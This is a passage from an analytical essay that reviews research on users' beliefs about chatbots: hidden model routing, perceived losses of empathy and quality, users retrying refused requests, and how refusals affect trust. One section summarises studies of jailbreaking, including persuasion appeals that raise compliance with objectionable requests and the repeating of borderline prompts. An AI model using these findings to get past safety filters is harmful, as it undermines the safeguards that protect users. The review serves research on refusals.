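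So users were right that a different model sometimes answered them, even when they had chosen one. OpenAI had announced the plan 25 days earlier, so any users who thought it had never mentioned the idea were mistaken. But users could not learn from a blog post about a future plan that the switching had begun or which of their messages it affected. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, added that they could not turn the switching off.

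On OpenAI's forum, users had competing explanations for what they saw. One, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, reported that the screen still showed GPT-4o while GPT-5 was answering. Another selected GPT-4o but found responses marked "GPT-5 used". That thread's title, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, mentions both substituted models and mislabelled responses. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user still suspected a bug after OpenAI's support staff had told them about safety routing.

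If a safety router is causing the unexpected labels, they should appear mostly on emotional messages, but if the labels are faulty, they should also appear on messages about recipes and spreadsheets.

Lex (2025), a ChatGPT user, came close to running this test in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges along with technical data that named the model behind each response, which is much better evidence than an impression that the tone has changed. In one pair of messages, Lex first asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, and GPT-5 answered. When Lex made much the same request but also praised the chatbot and called it by its nickname, "Nexus", a model called gpt-5-chat-safety answered instead.

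Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message triggered the router, and called the evidence "irrefutable". If the technical data were accurate, they show that ChatGPT could switch models when nobody was in distress. They do not show that every emotional message had this effect, because Lex looked for common features only among exchanges that had triggered the safety model. This excluded any emotional messages that GPT-5 answered as usual.

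The pair of messages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is only one pair and the second message added both praise and a name, either of which could have been the trigger. A better test would use four versions of the request: plain, with praise, with the name, and with both. The tester would send each version perhaps 50 times from copies of the same conversation and count how often the safety model answered.

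Lex also argued that OpenAI had contradicted itself by first limiting the router to acute distress and later extending it to emotional topics. The Decoder read the two statements similarly. The announcement of 2 September gave distress as an example but did not limit the router to such cases. It is fair to call the announcement vague, but the later statement did not contradict it.

Users' beliefs about the router could also go out of date quickly. On 3 October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's faster model, to handle distress better. It then began sending sensitive messages to that model, instead of to a reasoning model, when the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the retraining reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Someone who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner that week may therefore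 have seen a different model, or the same model after retraining.

On 11 December OpenAI also stopped switching users on its free and cheap Go plans to a reasoning model for harder questions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Anyone checking a belief about switching needs to know when the conversation took place and which plan the user was on.

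### Had newer models lost GPT-4o's empathy?

Many users, including those in the Keep4o movement to save GPT-4o, complained that its successors were cold and lacked GPT-4o's empathy. The complaint is partly about how users felt, which nobody can dispute. But it also implies that newer models respond to the same messages with less empathy, and researchers can test that.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested it with 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to a chatbot. They ran every script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 responses. An automated judge built on a language model then scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the averages for three of them.

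| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection: recognising danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety: avoiding harmful advice and leaving some matters to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

Empathy scores did not fall in the newer models. GPT-4o had the lowest average, though the small differences between the models could easily be due to chance. In the mental health conversations alone, the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), and the newer models again scored slightly higher.

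The changes in crisis detection and advice safety were clearer. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection dropped to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But in the script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this shift in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that users may have felt cared for when GPT-4o kept telling them to see a doctor. They also suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its occasional strikingly empathetic responses. Both ideas are plausible, but the study had no human participants, so it cannot show what users noticed or why they felt as they did. The second idea also lacks support in the data, because GPT-4o's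 empathy scores varied only a little more than GPT-5-mini's and the researchers list no significant difference in that variation.

The finding that empathy stayed the same has its own weaknesses. The judge, EmpathyC, is a product of Keido Labs, which the first author founded. The researchers disclose this. They had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts. The judge may also have scored too leniently to detect a difference, since all three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for any of them to score higher.

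The system prompt may also have hidden a difference between models. Every model was instructed to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". If newer models are colder by default, that instruction could have removed the coldness users complained about.

The study's choice of models is also doubtful. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. Keeman and Keeman describe it as the default for free users, but according to Gizmodo, the default was GPT-5.2 Instant from December 2025, the month before the protests that prompted the study. A small model matching GPT-4o is weak evidence that larger ones would too, but their style may differ.

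Keeman and Keeman may also have tested a different version of GPT-4o from the one that users missed. They used the API, and Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed API version of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version dates from November 2024. Keeman and Keeman do not say which version they tested.

A test through the API also leaves out parts of ChatGPT such as its system prompt, its memory of the user and its router. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer" after complaints, according to The Decoder. In January 2026 it changed the system prompt again to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The coldness users noticed may have come from these parts of the product, in which case the study could not have detected it.

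The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the newer models can express as much empathy as GPT-4o when asked to be warm, but weak evidence about what people experienced in ChatGPT. A better test would have shown people responses from ChatGPT without saying which model wrote each one. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so researchers could now run that test only on saved conversations.

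### Was a model secretly made worse?

People who believe that a provider has secretly made its chatbot worse are claiming that the responses are worse, that the provider caused the change, and that it did so on purpose without telling anyone. They can be right about the first two claims and wrong about the third.

Sometimes a user's belief already contains a prediction. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model seemed to spend less time reasoning than before. Anyone with a record of earlier response times can check this. OpenAI does make such changes. On 10 January 2026, it shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February.

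A general drop in quality is harder to establish, because a model's results vary a little even when nothing has changed. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Amazon to test whether measures that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate, which is roughly what suspicious users have in mind. The researchers give the model the same questions before and after a change and look only at the questions where the result differs. If the model is no worse, wrong answers should become right as often as right answers become wrong.

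The same method works for refusals. Suppose a chatbot answers 700 of 1,000 harmless but borderline requests in March and 680 of them in April. A test that treats the two months as separate samples gives a *p* of about 0.18, so the drop could well be chance. But suppose a comparison of each request's two results shows that the chatbot newly refused 60 requests and newly answered 40. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 60 or more of the 100 changes would be new refusals only about 3% of the time. The drop now looks real, because the 900 requests with unchanged results no longer add noise.

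In one test, Kübler and colleagues made a small open model store some of its working data less precisely, which saves memory. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but their method still detected the drop (*p* of about 0.00002). The method could detect drops as small as 0.3 points, and it raised no false alarms over changes that provably leave a model's output the same. They also recommend leaving out questions whose results hardly ever change, since these cost money to run and add no information. A test of refusals would therefore concentrate on borderline requests.

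Outsiders need results from before the change, but few users keep any, and by the time people start complaining it is too late to collect them. A researcher or regulator who wants to check such complaints should choose a set of requests now, run it every week and save the responses. The requests should differ in substance, because 50 rewordings of one request are not 50 separate pieces of evidence.

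Providers have confirmed several times that users were right about a decline in quality. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of poor and inconsistent responses. Anthropic eventually traced these to three bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two interfered with how some servers chose the next piece of text. On its status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs, and denied ever lowering quality on purpose, whether because of demand or for any other reason (*Model output quality*, 2025). Nothing in the account of the bugs contradicts this denial, but outsiders have only the company's own statement to rely on.

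A second episode, in spring 2026, is less clear-cut. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes had made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
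- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep responses short. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users who thought that Anthropic had deliberately made Claude less capable were partly right. The change of 4 March was deliberate, and Anthropic's tests had shown that it made Claude slightly less intelligent but faster. It was not secret, though, because a message in the program explained it. The bug was an accident. Anthropic intended the instruction to shorten responses, and weeks of internal testing had not revealed the harm.

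The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems. The API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested Claude only through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problems.

An investigation can also find no main cause. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a team to come up with possible causes and test them one by one. The team found several small problems, including slightly poorer results on some older hardware and a bug that made responses change language in mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that people were using Codex differently. More of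 their sessions were long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and its accuracy fell each time it did so. Some users may therefore have seen worse results because their usage had changed, even if the model had not.

The team found no single large fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, later traced a fault to a version of the Codex program released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The user reported it on 8 January 2026 with instructions for reproducing it, and a fix followed the next day. This fault cannot explain all the complaints, because they seem to have begun around mid-September, before that version came out.

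## Judging when beliefs about refusals lead to jailbreaking

Users test their beliefs about refusals, usually by changing the request and sending it again. One person, for example, told El Touny about rephrasing a refused question on the AI Action Plan. Even this rephrasing counts as jailbreaking, although the question was harmless.

Stories like this suggest a chain of five steps: a refusal, the user's explanation of it, a changed request, a result and a revised explanation. If users try again because of their explanation, providers could prevent some jailbreaking by correcting what users believe. But only the refusal, the changed request and the result leave a record, so the evidence is much better for some links than for others.

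| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The refusal leads to an explanation | A handful of users have explained refusals in interviews, usually long afterwards |
| The explanation leads to a changed request | Some enthusiasts describe letting a theory guide their wording, but this is untested |
| The changed request leads to a result | Researchers have measured this directly, mostly by sending the requests themselves |
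| The result leads to a revised explanation | Enthusiasts describe this from memory, but nobody has watched it happen |

Chat logs show what users do after a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 10,536 messages from ChatGPT conversations held between December 2022 and January 2024 and donated by 36 undergraduates at one university. When ChatGPT declined a task without attempting it, some students reworded the request or changed their goal and carried on. Others stopped, including one who replied "dumbass" and closed the window. The researchers point out that the logs could not show how students interpreted the refusal. A student who reworded may have thought that ChatGPT had misunderstood, that a particular word had set off a filter, or nothing in particular.

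### How many people try again

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides the best figures on how many people try to get round refusals. The researchers screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, a sample that closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed the 906 who remained after dropouts and quality checks. The answers describe the chatbots of mid-2024 and earlier, so the figures may well be different now.

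Of the 834 people whose answers the survey reports, 351 said a chatbot had intentionally refused them something. The survey then asked whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". Among those 351 people, 231 had tried, about half of them more than once, and 107 had not. The published figures do not account for the other 13.

The 231 people can be a quarter of users or two thirds of them, depending on the denominator.

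| Group | People | Share who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| All regular users analysed | 906 | 25% |
| Regular users with a reported answer about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| Regular users who had noticed a refusal | 351 | 66% |

The first two figures are useful to a provider that wants to know how many of its regular users have ever tried to get round a refusal. The third is better for studying how people respond to refusals, because it excludes people who had never noticed one and so had nothing to get round. About 36% of the adults screened were weekly users, and about 25% of the weekly users analysed had tried, which suggests roughly 9% of all UK adults, not counting people who used chatbots less often.

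The 66% is the share of people who tried to get round a refusal at least once, so the share of refusals that lead to an attempt could be lower. Someone who meets ten refusals and has a 10% chance of pushing back each time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once. But repeated refusals cannot explain the whole figure. Of the 351 people, 165 reported several refusals and 186 reported only one. Even if all 165 had tried to get round a refusal, at least 66 of the other 186 (35%) must have tried too. The true share among people who had met only one refusal may be a little lower, because the questionnaire offered only "once" and "frequently", and someone who had met two or three refusals might have chosen "once".

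### What the survey counted as jailbreaking

The survey question about trying again covers very different behaviour. One person commented that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly" and that they were doing nothing wrong. Another was writing a book with the chatbot's help. The survey counts both the same way as someone seeking dangerous information. Grosse and Ebert deliberately chose a broad definition, and they suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of these cases better than "jailbreaking". A provider that treats every reworded request as an attack will therefore greatly overestimate how many of its users are hostile.

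The word "intentionally" causes a different problem, because people have to interpret the refusal before they report it. Some users think a chatbot has stopped working when it refuses. They might truthfully answer that it had never intentionally refused them, and the survey would then skip the question about trying again. Other people may have reported refusals that were actually faults or limits on what the chatbot could do. Asked how they had noticed the refusal, 47 people mentioned an error message and 159 said the chatbot kept failing to provide what they wanted.

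The survey had no question about why people thought the chatbot had refused. The comment about being misinterpreted is the only clear folk theory in the published results, and it appears only because the person volunteered it.

The survey asked the 231 people who had tried to get refused output why they did so. Exploring the chatbot's limits was a motive for 129, entertainment for 121 and getting information for 120, or about half of the group in each case. People could choose more than one motive. Of the 231, 65 chose two and 38 chose all three, which leaves 128 with only one. (Grosse and Ebert report 191 with only one, but that would bring the total to 294.) Nearly half of those who tried did not say they wanted the information.

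### Trial and error among enthusiasts

Interviews give a better idea of what people think while jailbreaking. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included security researchers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. All said they meant no harm, though people with criminal plans would be unlikely to agree to an interview.

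Most of these enthusiasts attacked chatbots for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another would wonder whether a model would do something, then spend an hour or two trying variations. Some wanted to expose risks before people came to rely on the technology. Others did it for their job, to help them get one, or for attention on social media. Curiosity and fun were also common motives in the British survey, although its participants were regular chatbot users rather than enthusiasts.

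Many of the enthusiasts, then, started jailbreaking because they wanted to find out what the model would do, not because it had refused a request. They saw refusals as part of the challenge.

They also did not always have an explanation. Inie and colleagues describe an "alchemist mindset", in which people mix things together and see what happens without knowing why. One participant called it "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". The same participant liked to talk about models in terms of magic as a reminder not to believe their own hype about them. People with this mindset had almost no theory, but they still tried to jailbreak models.

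Other participants did have a picture of the guardrails, most commonly a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. A few said instead that the model's makers had "baked" ethics or morality into it. Both pictures are partly right, since guardrails include filters as well as training. Someone who imagines a wall might look for a gap in it, and has more reason to expect one than someone who imagines a baked-in tendency. But the researchers did not check whether people with different pictures wrote different requests, and some of the metaphors may have been only figures of speech.

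One participant reported writing requests to fit their theory of how the quality of the writing in the training data affected the model's answers. This comes closer to showing the link between belief and action, but it is still the participant's own account of their habits.

Many participants also shared screenshots on Twitter, Reddit and private channels, and adapted what had worked for others. Someone can copy a successful request without a theory of why chatbots refuse, as long as they believe it might work again.

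### How luck keeps a false theory alive

When a refused request succeeds after a user changes it, the change may not be the reason. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested how well current models help to design interactive stories, and models refused several of its harmless creative requests. Some refusals went away when the researchers sent the request again, and others only after they added information about what they wanted. Claude Fable 5 wrongly classed four requests as "violative cyber content" and kept doing so over several attempts.

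The researchers do not report how many refusals were overcome by simply repeating the request. In Larsen's tests of small models, however, responses to the same harmful prompt usually agreed. Only 7% to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model, had fewer than 16 matching responses out of 20. One of these produced two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. Repeating a request is therefore unlikely to get a user past a firm refusal, but it could easily work if the request is borderline.

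Suppose a chatbot refuses a borderline request 80% of the time, however the user words it. Someone who tries five wordings has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.8⁵). If one works, the user credits that wording, though it only happened to come last. The user now has the answer and no reason to continue, so they don't test the theory again.

If the user did keep testing, the theory should not last long. Suppose the user starts out thinking it equally likely that the new wording works 90% of the time or that it makes no difference and any wording works 20% of the time. A success is 4.5 times as likely if the new wording helps (0.9/0.2), so one success should raise the user's confidence in it from 50% to 82%. A failure is eight times as likely if the wording makes no difference (0.8/0.1), so one failure should then cut that confidence to 36%, and a second to 7%.

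These calculations only help people who count their failures. Most of the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised record of their prompts or the responses, and one called their notes "a jumbled mess". Sharing makes the problem worse. If 1,000 people try a wording that has no effect and 20% get an answer anyway, those 200 have the most reason to post about it. Readers will see plenty of successes and few of the 800 failures.

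People who count responses can also misread the result. One participant described people who generate 100 responses to a single prompt, get 12 toxic ones, and conclude that "the model is 12% toxic". That rate applies only to the prompt they tested, which they may have chosen because it was likely to cause trouble. Another prompt might never produce a toxic response.

### When a patch makes a true theory false

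Sometimes a user's theory is right until the provider changes the system. Inie and colleagues call prompts "fragile" because developers keep updating their models. During the two months of interviews, participants saw approaches stop working from one week to the next. The researchers add that specific methods usually go out of date sooner than the general ideas behind them.

For example, the belief that Claude Fable 5 blocks nearly all biology questions was right at launch but badly out of date after Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026.

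Updates can also lead users to form false theories. Someone whose question was refused in July, and who reworded it in late August and got an answer, could easily believe that the new wording had made the difference, when the retrained filter would have allowed the original wording too.

People can also keep a false theory by assuming there has been a patch. When a wording that worked by chance stops working, its user can decide that the provider noticed the loophole and closed it. Users can check this by sending both the original request and the reworded one repeatedly. If the original now succeeds just as often, the wording probably makes no difference, at least in the current version.

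### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

Users can also keep a folk theory because it works. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary social appeals raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three models. Treating a chatbot like a person can thus predict its behaviour without explaining it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Meincke notes that these systems have no "lived or shared experience" that would make them respond as people do. The researchers do not know exactly why the appeals work, but they suspect that models learned the pattern from human writing and training that rewards cooperative answers.

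Someone who thinks a chatbot refuses because it is unwilling may misunderstand the cause but still correctly expect that persuasion can work. Teaching that person how language models work would improve their explanation of refusals, but they would still have a reason to try persuasion.

Users would still give their appeals too much credit. If 35.3% of requests succeed without an appeal and 51.3% succeed with one, about 69% (35.3/51.3) of the successes that follow an appeal would probably have happened anyway.

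### Does the belief cause the attempt?

Perhaps people try to get around refusals because they are curious or need the answer, and their beliefs about why the chatbot refused affect only how they try. If so, correcting a false belief would change how users word their next requests but not how many of them try.

The interviews support this view for enthusiasts. Enthusiasts were motivated by fun and curiosity, and many were happy to proceed without an explanation. One said that finding something worth doing was a large part of the problem, and that with an actual goal, "I'm full of ideas". For this person, ideas about how to reach a goal came after the goal itself.

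The British survey seems to point the same way, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Its list of motives had no option for people who thought the refusal was a mistake, so a person whose request the chatbot had misread had to write that in. The most popular answer, exploring the chatbot's limits, was added only after volunteers who tested the questionnaire suggested it. An option about mistaken refusals might have been popular too.

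Expertise does not seem to be necessary either. Inie and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which people with no special knowledge of language models jailbroke them, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often. In the British survey, people who rated themselves as better with chatbots were also more likely to have tried jailbreaking. People with a theory may be more willing to act on it, or practice may make people feel skilled. However, self-rated skill did not predict attempts when Grosse and Ebert included other characteristics, such as age and gender, in a statistical model.

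Beliefs probably matter most when a user decides whether a refusal is final. In the logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, one user insisted that the chatbot was able to give the output, and so plainly thought the refusal was not final. Someone who thinks the chatbot lacks the ability, or that the company will never allow the answer, has much less reason to keep trying and may go to another service instead. In the British survey, 107 people had noticed a refusal and never tried to get round one. Their reasons could have helped to settle this, but the survey did not collect them. They may have thought it was impossible, agreed with the refusal or not cared enough about the answer.

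On balance, curiosity explains enthusiasts' jailbreak attempts better than their beliefs about refusals do. Beliefs may have more influence on people who need an answer and think the chatbot has made a mistake, but the evidence for this is indirect. Providers would probably help these users more by reducing over-refusals than by correcting their beliefs, because a user who gets an answer the first time has no refusal to get around.

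Someone reading a chat log should therefore be cautious about attributing a jailbreak attempt to a user's belief about refusals, and should not do so only because the user reworded a request. The evidence is fairly good if the user stated the belief before changing the request, the change makes sense under that belief but not under the obvious alternatives, and the user tried a different approach when the change failed.

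### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment could separate need from belief. Participants would ask a test chatbot for something harmless, and it would always decline the first time. The researchers would vary two things at random:

- **The explanation.** Half the participants would see a notice blaming the wording of the request, and the other half a notice blaming a company rule about the topic.
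- **The need.** Half of each group would earn a bonus for getting the answer.

If need alone drives attempts, the bonus should change how many people try again, and the notices should change only what they write. If beliefs matter too, fewer people should try again after reading about a company rule. With about 370 people per notice, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 66% to 56% in the share who try again.

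The researchers should ask only some participants to explain the refusal before they continue, since the question itself could prompt people to invent a theory. They should also have the chatbot answer or refuse the second request at random, regardless of its wording. Participants who got an answer would then say why they thought the chatbot had answered this time. Anyone who credited their new wording would be wrong, so the researchers could see how readily a chance success creates a false theory. Afterwards, they would need to tell all participants that the second response was random, to avoid leaving them with false theories.

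## Judging how refusals affect trust and continued use

After a refusal, a user may try again, doubt the chatbot, trust it more because it seems careful, or stop using it. Researchers usually look for these effects by asking people how satisfied they were, but satisfaction is a poor guide to trust or continued use. Someone can hate a refusal and keep using the chatbot, or enjoy an answer without believing it.

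Anyone reading a study of refusals should therefore check which of these outcomes the researchers measured.

| Outcome | What it means | A direct way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The user likes the response | A rating, or a choice between two responses |
| Belief | The user thinks the answer is true | A rating of each answer's accuracy |
| Reliance | The user acts on the answer | A decision the user makes after reading it |
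| Continued use | The user comes back | Account activity over the following weeks |

A user's explanation of the refusal is separate from all four. The two largest studies of reactions to refusals did not ask for one.

### Preferring a false answer to no answer

The experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* comes closest to separating satisfaction from belief. In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 American adults and showed each 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants clicked to reveal each response, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers prepared the responses in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they knew which answers were true and which false.

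The study had five groups of participants. Some groups saw only a refusal, "I'm unable to answer that question." Others also saw a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5.

| Group | People | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction with refusals |
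|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 121 | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Few refusals, no reason | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few refusals, with a reason | 120 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many refusals, no reason | 120 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many refusals, with a reason | 118 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, participants liked true answers best, then false answers, then refusals. On average, answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants also rated false answers about 0.8 points lower than true ones for accuracy, so they could tell to some extent that the false answers were less accurate, but still preferred them to refusals.

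This does not mean that people happily accept answers they know to be false. The accuracy ratings averaged 3.5, which puts true answers at roughly 3.9 and false ones at 3.1, around the middle of the scale. Many participants must have found the false answers fairly convincing, and someone who believes a false answer has good reason to be satisfied with it. Participants also lost nothing by being misinformed, and they might have felt differently about a false answer that cost them money.

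Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 responses, a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. With four, the rise was 0.18 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.11). Even the best-liked refusals averaged less than 2 out of 5.

The refusals did not lower participants' opinion of the other responses. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two refusals with reasons. Replacing two responses that score 3.38 with two that score 1.91 would bring the average down to about 3.22, so the refusals' own low scores account for nearly all of the difference.

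### Do users take refusals as a sign of caution?

Refusals could cause misplaced trust if users infer from them that the chatbot answers only when it is sure. If participants had reasoned this way, those who saw a few refusals should have rated the remaining answers as more accurate than those who saw none. If frequent refusals made the system look incompetent, those who saw four refusals should have given lower ratings.

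Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between the five groups in ratings of accuracy (*p* = 0.79) or in estimates of how confident the system was in its answers. Participants did think the system was less confident when it refused than when it answered, so they seem to have understood a refusal as uncertainty about that one question. They did not infer that the system had high standards for answering the others.

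This is good evidence that a few refusals do not automatically make people believe a chatbot's other answers. It is weaker evidence about what people would learn from using a careful chatbot, one that refused mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong. Exactly half of the answers in every group were false, so the system that refused was no more reliable when it did answer, and participants were right not to trust its answers more. People who used a careful chatbot for months and checked some of its answers might come to trust the rest.

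The refusals in this experiment also concerned missing or conflicting information. A user who sees a chatbot decline to discuss weapons might draw quite different conclusions about its answers on tax. The researchers did not ask participants why they thought the system had refused, so some may have attributed the refusals to caution without letting that affect their ratings.

After the 18 questions, participants judged the system as a whole on 13 items, including how trustworthy, reliable and useful it was and whether they intended to use it in future. The researchers averaged these into one score, and again the groups did not differ significantly. With samples of this size, they would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 points between the group that saw no refusals and everyone else. So people can strongly dislike each refusal and still rate the system about as highly as people who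 saw none. However, intention to use the system was only one of the 13 items, and the study did not track what participants used afterwards.

Participants with a high "need for cognitive closure", roughly a dislike of uncertainty, did mark the system down for refusing. The researchers measured this trait before the experiment. Among people well above average on it, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. These people were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones, so a provider that cut refusals to please them would give them more false answers, which they would be less likely than other users to notice.

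### How refusals fare beside an answer

People's choices between responses suggest that the reason for a refusal matters too. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see responses from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons with only one request and trained a model to classify the responses. The classification separated ethical refusals, which cited safety, law or appropriateness, from technical refusals, which cited a lack of ability or information. This is close to the division between "should not" and "cannot". The model's labels matched Pasch's own in 88% of test cases.

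| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals only 4%. The table leaves out answers that came with a disclaimer.

Pasch also adjusted for differences such as which models were competing, how long their responses were and whether the rival refused too. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21. The larger figure can't be true of a typical answer, which wins only 36% of the time to begin with. The statistical method produces such a figure because it fits straight lines, which can predict chances below zero. But the gap between the two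 kinds of refusal is far too large to be luck.

It is less clear why ethical refusals did worse. Pasch suggests that they seem patronising because they imply a judgement of the user, whereas people accept technical limits as a fact about the system. Voters gave no reasons, so the votes can't show whether users saw refusals this way.

The requests may explain part of the gap. A technical refusal often follows a request that no chatbot could fulfil without the right tools, such as one for the current price of gold. A rival model that answers anyway may give an obviously poor answer, so visitors may prefer the refusal. An ethical refusal is more likely to be compared with a response that did what the visitor asked. Ethical refusals would then lose more often even if visitors did not care about the reason given.

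Many of the ethical refusals may also have been over-refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the requests that led to them. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7% of comparisons, and refusals of flagged ones won 11%. Even when the tool flagged a request as seeking help with something illegal, refusals won only 15% of comparisons and lost 34%, with the rest tied. But the voters had made the requests themselves, so they were not neutral judges of whether a model should refuse.

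Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they would in everyday use. A ChatGPT user who gets a refusal sees only that response and may assume that the request was impossible. An Arena visitor often sees another model fulfil the same request alongside it, which makes the refusal look unnecessary. Arena votes are useful for predicting which of two models people will prefer, but they don't measure how many people would abandon a chatbot because it refused.

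### Reliance is the missing measurement

Neither study measured whether people acted on what they read. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came closer, in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information about. In more than half of those cases, users accepted the wrong answer, whereas a refusal would have left them with no answer.

Researchers could measure reliance by adding one step to the experiment with 18 questions. Participants would give their own answer to each question before and after seeing the chatbot's response, and earn money for each correct final answer. The researchers could then compare how often people abandoned a correct answer for the chatbot's false one when the chatbot had refused an earlier question and when it had not. A difference would show that refusals affect reliance, regardless of how satisfied people said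 they were.

### False beliefs about protection

Misplaced trust also includes relying on protections that don't exist. In two interview studies, each with 21 people in the United States, some participants believed their data had such protections.

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to start booking a hotel through Gemini and through ChatGPT, using made-up personal details. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew a diagram of where they thought their information went.

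Their drawings for Gemini showed four different pictures:

- Four people thought Gemini itself handled the booking, with help from Google.
- Four saw it as a window through which they dealt with Google.
- Four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing.
- Nine thought Gemini passed their details straight to the hotel service, and left Google, as its parent company, out of the picture.

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew diagrams in which information went from the user to ChatGPT and then to Expedia, and OpenAI did not appear.

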